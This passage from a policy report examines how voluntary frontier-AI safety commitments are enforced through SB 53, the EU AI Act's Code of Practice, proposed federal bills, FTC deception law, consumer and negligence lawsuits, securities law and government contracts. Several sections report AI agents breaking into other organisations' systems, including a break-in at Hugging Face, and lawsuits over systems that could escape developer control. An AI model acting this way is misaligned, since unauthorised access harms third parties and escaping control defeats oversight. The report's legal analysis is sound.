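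Three rules limit how vague a framework can be. It has to address all ten subjects, so a company can't leave out weight security or internal use. The ban on false statements also applies to general claims, so a company that described its testing as "rigorous" after doing none could face a penalty, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which should help with the quiet revisions that Zhu found.

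The law makes it harder for a company to hide that it has weakened its framework, but does not prevent it from doing so. The 30 days run from the date of the change, so on a literal reading, a company could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model under the weaker rules on 10 March, and explain the change on 30 March.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legal document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This is a reasonable way to test promises the company may need to revise, but breaking the better-known policy isn't automatically a violation of SB 53.

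The objection is therefore mostly right about how these laws affect new promises. It is less persuasive about existing ones, because companies had already published some specific commitments, and deleting them publicly has a downside. The laws would work better if regulators set a minimum level of detail. They could require each framework to state how many people test a model, for how long, and which result would delay its release, while letting the company choose the numbers. A company could still choose low numbers, but outsiders could compare them with its competitors'.

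### California's investigation of OpenAI

By early December 2026, California had not announced a penalty under SB 53, though its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had begun to use other powers. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

In August, California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in late September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Unlike METR and CAISI, the state can demand evidence by subpoena, but it may not get quick answers. When Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, the state accused the company of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer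 hacking spree*, 2026).

The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision in its caption, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes. Even so, the state led with older, more general laws in its first big case over a frontier model.

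The likely reason is that they suit the facts better. SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its conduct. Under SB 53, the state would also have had to connect the break-in to a particular sentence in OpenAI's framework, a false statement about catastrophic risk, or a missing report. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments took place under strict control and constant oversight. If a court finds that this assurance was false, a similar claim under SB 53 would become much more plausible, at least if it concerned catastrophic risk.

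### The EU's Code of Practice and the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, test them with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

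The Act gives little detail about how to do all this, so the Code of Practice fills in the steps. Signing it is voluntary. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties, at least until official technical standards exist. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way, and the European Commission has warned that such companies may receive more requests for information.

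Besides the risk assessments and tiers described earlier, the Code's safety chapter has these main demands:

- The company sends its framework to the EU's AI Office and keeps it up to date.
- It gives the office a report on each model, normally by the time it releases the model, with its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.
- It brings in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or it can't find anyone qualified.
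- It assigns responsibility for each kind of risk and provides enough staff and money.
- It reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The Code's reporting deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the kind of model-weight theft that California's law seems not to cover. But California requires more public disclosure. Under the Code, companies send most of the detail to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to manage the risks.

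Most leading Western developers signed the Code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The major Chinese developers were not among the initial signatories. Meta must still comply with the Act, and refusing may be riskier than signing because Meta has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

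This is why a vague framework is less useful to a company in Europe than in California. If a company signed the Code and promised only "appropriate testing", California would check whether it had carried out appropriate testing. The Commission could decide that the testing was too weak to meet the company's duty to assess systemic risk, and the framework's wording would not change that duty.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, have experts evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million. A 2% chance of that fine is an expected loss of $6 million, which is more than the $5 million saved by skipping tests.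 California's maximum fine for one violation wouldn't outweigh that saving even if the company were certain to be fined.

No company was publicly known to have been fined under these powers by early December. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, so the absence of fines isn't yet evidence that the Commission is reluctant to impose them. For now, a comparison of maximum penalties shows only what companies could face.

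### Federal attempts to override state laws

The state laws may not last in their present form. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Trump administration then issued an executive order that aims to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so all three acts remain law, but Congress could override them or a court could strike them down. Six senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat, have proposed a bill to cancel the order, according to his office's *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026).

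In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If such a ban began in January 2027, it would probably block New York's act from its first day and prevent the first two years of audits in Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

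A September draft from Senate negotiators would have overridden state laws but offered more in exchange. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That could be a good trade for safety, since no state can currently stop a release under its frontier AI law, but it would be a bad one if state laws were overridden and the federal government never used its new power. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

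### Senator Warner's bill

On the day that the six companies signed the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to get the Senate to pass binding rules. Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) lists its other main requirements:

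- Frontier developers would give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release.
- They would put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Executive Order 14409 allows for up to 30 days of voluntary access, whereas the bill would have required at least 45 days. That is too short for a laboratory trial like the eight-week one with novices, but it would give testers much more time than they have had for many models. The bill's ordinary deadline for reporting incidents was more lenient than any of the states'.

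Warner asked for unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, preferred a role for "independent judges", and said that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork of state laws". The objection about authority has some force, because a board that both sets and enforces the standards could make the same mistake in both, and the bill's main terms, as reported, don't require another body to check its work. But that is a reason to add appeals or outside review, and Cruz could have proposed either as an amendment if the bill had gone through a committee first.

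The failed request shows little about how many senators support the idea, because there was no vote. Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued the same day for mandatory testing before release. Even the Accord's text includes the concession that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ..." *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner promised to keep pushing the bill.

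An earlier Warner bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, would have been harsher. It would have required developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, and fined them at least $100,000 for each day a model stayed available in violation, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). At the minimum rate, the fine would reach California's maximum for a single violation after ten days and exceed $36 million after a year.

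The November elections improved the prospects for a federal law, because Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but not end the patchwork of state laws. Trump can still veto a bill, and his administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. For at least the first part of 2027, American developers will therefore have to follow three similar state laws, while the federal government asks them to keep their voluntary commitments.

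## Lawsuits and penalties under general law

A company can break a voluntary promise without violating any AI statute, but it may still have broken laws that apply to every business. Companies may not mislead their customers or investors, they may have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and they have to keep their contracts with the government. Judges and regulators developed most of these rules long before dual-use AI models existed, so lawyers have to apply principles from older cases on other subjects, such as television antennas and tugboats.

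### Deception: two sentences about red-teaming

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and still uses the test for deception that the FTC (1983) set out in a letter to Congress. A practice is deceptive if it has these elements:

1. The company makes a representation, omits something or does something that is likely to mislead.
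2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was misled to prove deception. If a company releases five models in a year and red-teams only three, whether it has deceived its customers depends heavily on what it said about red-teaming on its website.

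| | "We red-team every model before release" | "We aim to red-team our models" |
|---|---|---|
| What customers learn | A test took place each time | The company intends to test |
| Is it false? | Yes, for two of the five models | Only if the company had no such intention |
| Would it mislead a reasonable customer? | Yes, because it is a plain statement of fact | Probably not, unless the context makes it sound like a fact |
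| Is it material? | The FTC would presume so, because it is an express claim about safety | Perhaps, but this matters only if it misleads |
| Likely outcome | Deceptive | Not deceptive |

The second sentence still carries some legal risk. The FTC can act against a company for stating an opinion it doesn't honestly hold, and would probably treat a stated aim the same way. A company with no red team, no budget for one and no plan to hire one could hardly have been aiming to test its models. It also couldn't safely print "Every model tested" in large letters and add "where feasible" in a footnote, because fine print might not correct a misleading headline.

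Vague wording is also riskier under deception law than under California's SB 53. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by saying its framework was ambiguous. That defence would be weaker in a deception case if customers could reasonably have read the framework the other way and cared about the difference.

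Materiality is probably the biggest obstacle. The FTC presumes that express claims matter to customers, partly because companies choose to advertise them, but a company could argue that customers don't choose a chatbot because of a pledge made to governments in Seoul. This argument is fairly strong for a long safety framework that few customers read, but much weaker if sales staff send the framework to banks and hospitals that ask about safety.

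### Zoom, Facebook and the cost of a first offence

The FTC has often acted on broken promises about privacy and security, which resemble promises about red-teaming because customers can't check them. In 2020, it accused the video-call company Zoom of falsely claiming to offer end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from seeing users' calls, but Zoom kept keys that could have given it access. Zoom settled and agreed to a security programme with regular outside assessments, but paid no fine.

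The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first violation of section 5, but it can fine a company that violates an FTC order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A company that saves $5 million by skipping a round of tests therefore risks mostly legal bills, bad publicity and years of supervision the first time. If it then violates an FTC order, it could face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and a false claim about the tests may count as thousands of violations if it reached thousands of customers.

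Deception law protects customers who didn't get what the company promised. The victims of a cyber-attack or a biological weapon may never have used the model, so even a large fine would protect them only indirectly. The ban on unfair practices could cover harm to them, but the FTC would have to prove that the injury was substantial, that people couldn't reasonably avoid it, and that the benefits didn't outweigh it.

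In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review earlier cases that might burden innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. It became much more active after the agent break-ins of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency had subpoenaed both companies as part of an investigation that began in the summer.

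The FTC sent AI companies subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). They cover records of incidents and safeguards as well as marketing material, which the FTC would need to compare the companies' claims with their conduct. Curi's source said the FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. The subpoenas don't mean that the FTC has found a violation.

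### Two attempts to stop new models

Private groups and state officials can use similar laws without waiting for the FTC. In two pending cases, the plaintiffs are asking judges to restrict the development of new models, which goes well beyond punishing false advertising.

| | Public Citizen and others | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 12 November 2026, San Francisco | 1 June 2026, Highlands County; request to stop new models on 28 September |
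| Defendants | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Claim | Unfair business practices, including creating a public nuisance | Deceptive and unfair practices, and public nuisance |
| Remedy sought | An order against further development of the most advanced models | A temporary order against new models without independent safeguards, and limits on ChatGPT |
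| Defence | None filed by 13 November | OpenAI argued that the case belonged in federal court, and later pointed to its own pause in training |
| Status in mid-November | No ruling | Back in state court, with the request pending |

The consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits base their lawsuit on California's unfair competition law, which the state's attorney general also used against OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. These include letting AI systems improve themselves, developing superintelligence, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

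The nonprofits' case relies more on the companies' own warnings than on broken promises. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The plaintiffs argue that companies that believe this and can't reliably control their systems shouldn't be building them. A company therefore couldn't win just by proving that it had kept every voluntary commitment.

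The nonprofits first have to show that they have a right to sue, because private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That may be enough, since the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

The remedy will be harder to obtain. The companies can argue that California's legislature already chose, in SB 53, to regulate frontier models through disclosure rather than a ban. A judge would also have to define which models are too advanced and supervise compliance at five companies. The claim about hacking looks stronger, because unauthorised access to computers is already illegal, whereas no statute bans the development of superintelligence. A court that agreed with the nonprofits on hacking could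 order the companies to contain their test agents without halting all development.

Florida's case is closer to the red-teaming example. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) challenges OpenAI's advertising of ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and reliable enough to help run a 2,000-acre farm. It also cites OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The mission statement is too general to be a strong basis for a deception claim. OpenAI could call the line about experts obvious exaggeration, but the FTC once rejected that defense from a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle".

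OpenAI's first defence was to move the case to federal court, on the grounds that Florida had referred to a federal law on children's privacy (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). The dispute over which court should hear the case took up much of the summer and did not settle whether anyone had misled Floridians.

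Florida then asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and prevent the company from misrepresenting the product's safety. Florida cited the break-in at Hugging Face among its evidence and argued that OpenAI's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

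OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and wouldn't resume until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). It also wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. The pause makes an injunction look less urgent, but OpenAI can end it whenever it likes. With an injunction in place, a court could punish OpenAI for resuming early.

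Still, the part of the request about new models is not closely related to the original lawsuit, which is mainly about how OpenAI sold ChatGPT and whom it harmed. A judge who accepted all of Florida's evidence about advertising might order OpenAI to change its advertisements without restricting its research.

On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI separately under their consumer protection laws. They accuse it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and some want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that these are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states are also seeking financial penalties, which can be very large when a product has millions of users. In Florida, the maximum is normally $10,000 per wilful violation, so 1,000 violations could cost $10 million. *Eight states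 sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the eight lawsuits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. By comparison, the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

These cases concern harm to ordinary users much more than weapons or cyber-attacks. An attorney general can have an injured teenager's parents testify to a jury, but may struggle to find a customer harmed because a company skipped a biological red-teaming exercise. General consumer law will therefore probably do more to enforce promises about chatbots' behaviour than promises about rare, severe misuse.

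General law can also penalise companies for taking precautions together. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating to slow AI development and so harming paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The same companies also face a suit for refusing to stop. A company that pauses on its own faces little antitrust risk. An agreement among competitors to pause is riskier, even though it would do more to relieve the pressure to race.

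### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually on Form S-1. If the final version contains a material falsehood, or leaves out something needed to make it accurate, people who bought the shares can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that they read the statement.

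Suppose an AI company states in writing that it red-teams every model, then sells 50 million shares at $100 each. Journalists later discover that it skipped two models, and the share price falls to $90. Investors could claim up to $500 million, a hundred times the $5 million the company saved by skipping the tests. The company could reduce that sum by showing that the price fell for other reasons, but the potential sanction is far larger than any in the state AI laws.

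Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, unless they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore have a good reason to ask for the red team's records before the sale. No safety pledge requires this kind of verification, but the reviewers are mostly lawyers and accountants, who may not be able to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

Investors' claims, like customers', depend on how a company words its statements. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled investors by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was violating it. The court considered the code aspirational, and courts would probably view "we aim to red-team our models" the same way. Factual claims about safety are riskier. The mining company Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle accusations that it had misled investors about the safety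 of its dams, one of which had collapsed and killed 270 people. Some of the disputed claims came from its sustainability reports, so a company can't assume that securities law doesn't cover what it publishes voluntarily.

In its amended S-1 of 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs cite this warning. The filing also contains the forecast behind Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

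A forecast isn't false merely because events turn out differently. But under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, a company can be liable for stating an opinion it doesn't sincerely hold, or for leaving out facts about the opinion's basis if the omission makes the opinion misleading. Congress gave many corporate forecasts extra protection in 1995, but excluded those made in an initial public offering.

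There is no public evidence that Anthropic's statement was false. However, its August risk report expressed less certainty about the speed-up in private than in public. If a company left similar doubts out of an S-1, investors could argue that it had omitted the information they most needed.

Warning investors about a risk makes it harder for them to sue if the harm later occurs, but the warning gives a company less protection if the harm has already occurred. In a case against Facebook, a federal appeals court held in 2023 that describing misuse of data as a mere possibility could mislead investors if the company knew it had already happened. An AI company might likewise mislead investors by writing that its agents "could" break into other organisations' systems if it knew they had already done so.

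The Public Citizen suit gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risks, because the plaintiffs use such warnings as evidence. Securities law gives companies a reason to say more, at least if they sell shares to the public. A company that removed its warning about uninsurable harm might look slightly better to a judge in San Francisco, but it would have a much weaker defence against its shareholders after a disaster.

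### Negligence and the standard of care

People harmed by a model can sue for negligence even if the company never promised them anything. They have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026) describes Florida's case against OpenAI as a negligence suit.

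Courts often look at what other companies in the industry do, but common practice doesn't settle what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather forecast. Most tug operators didn't supply radios at the time. The court held the owner liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. An AI company therefore can't rely on the fact that its competitors also skip tests.

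The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. In the fraud example, the safeguards stop 16 of the 20 added frauds a year. If each fraud costs its victim $50,000, the safeguards prevent $800,000 in losses, so a company that refused to spend $500,000 on them would look negligent. At $20,000 per fraud, they would prevent only $320,000, and the refusal would look reasonable. Few judges apply the formula this literally, but it shows why a court would want the estimates that NIST AI 800-1 asks companies to record.

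Published guidance can help show which precautions were known and practical. Courts regularly admit voluntary safety standards as evidence of reasonable care but do not treat them as conclusive. NIST AI 800-1 has some advantages as evidence because a government agency wrote it, industry experts commented on it, and it recommends specific steps, such as telling the red team at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker would know.

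The draft also has obvious weaknesses. It is unfinished, it lets companies choose other methods, and a jury can't tell from words like "adequate" what a company should have done. The legal risk that worried the SIIA is probably small, because a court would give little weight to a recommendation that nobody yet knows how to carry out. The draft is most likely to matter on basic points. If a company gave every employee a copy of its model's weights, an expert witness could cite the draft to show that the danger was well known. A company that had followed the draft could also cite it, but could still lose.

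A company's own safety framework may be better evidence, because the company can't claim that it didn't know about the precaution or thought it impractical. This gives companies a reason to promise less, as SB 53 does. But the incentive is weaker in negligence cases, because a company that promises nothing still has to take reasonable care.

Causation may be a bigger obstacle than the standard of care. A victim normally has to show that the company's failure more likely than not caused the harm. In the fraud example, 30 frauds succeed each year with the first model and no safeguards, and 10 of those would have happened anyway. The chance that the model made the difference to any one victim is 20 in 30, or 67%. The second model adds 10 frauds to a baseline of 30, so the chance is 10 in 40, or 25%. The second company would argue that the criminals would otherwise have used the first model,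 although a court might not let it escape liability by pointing to a competitor's bad product.

Victims can do better than these averages if they can get the criminals' conversations with the model, which might show that the model wrote the message that fooled them. The company holds those logs, so victims may need a court order to see them. The company will also argue that the fraudster, not its model, caused the loss. Courts don't always accept this defence when a crime was foreseeable, and a company that has written a threat profile for this kind of fraud will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

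### The government as a customer

A government can make voluntary guidance binding on its suppliers by putting it in their contracts. Many US defence contractors, for example, have to follow NIST SP 800-171, which sets out how to protect sensitive information, because their contracts require it. An agency could similarly refuse to buy a model unless the developer followed specific practices from NIST AI 800-1 and let the agency see the records.

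Breaking such a term can cost a contractor far more than the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that lies to get paid may owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules. A former employee brought the case and received $2.61 million of the settlement. An AI engineer who knew that a company had invented its red-teaming results for a federal contract would have a similar incentive to report it, making detection more likely.

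The Trump administration has already used contracts to influence how models behave. An executive order of July 2025 directed agencies to require ideological neutrality from the language models they buy, and to make a supplier that breaks this term pay for removing its model. The same kind of clause could cover safeguards against misuse.

But a buyer can also use its power to weaken a company's restrictions. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March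 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

The government was entitled to look for another supplier, and it could reasonably argue that elected officials, rather than a company, should decide how the military uses its tools. The supply-chain label is harder to defend because it went well beyond declining to buy. It also left a company much worse off for keeping a restriction than for dropping one, especially since OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order.

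The dispute shows the risk of relying on procurement to enforce safety guidance. An agency that urgently wants a new model can waive a safety clause or never ask for the records, and members of the public usually can't sue to enforce a contract between the government and its supplier.
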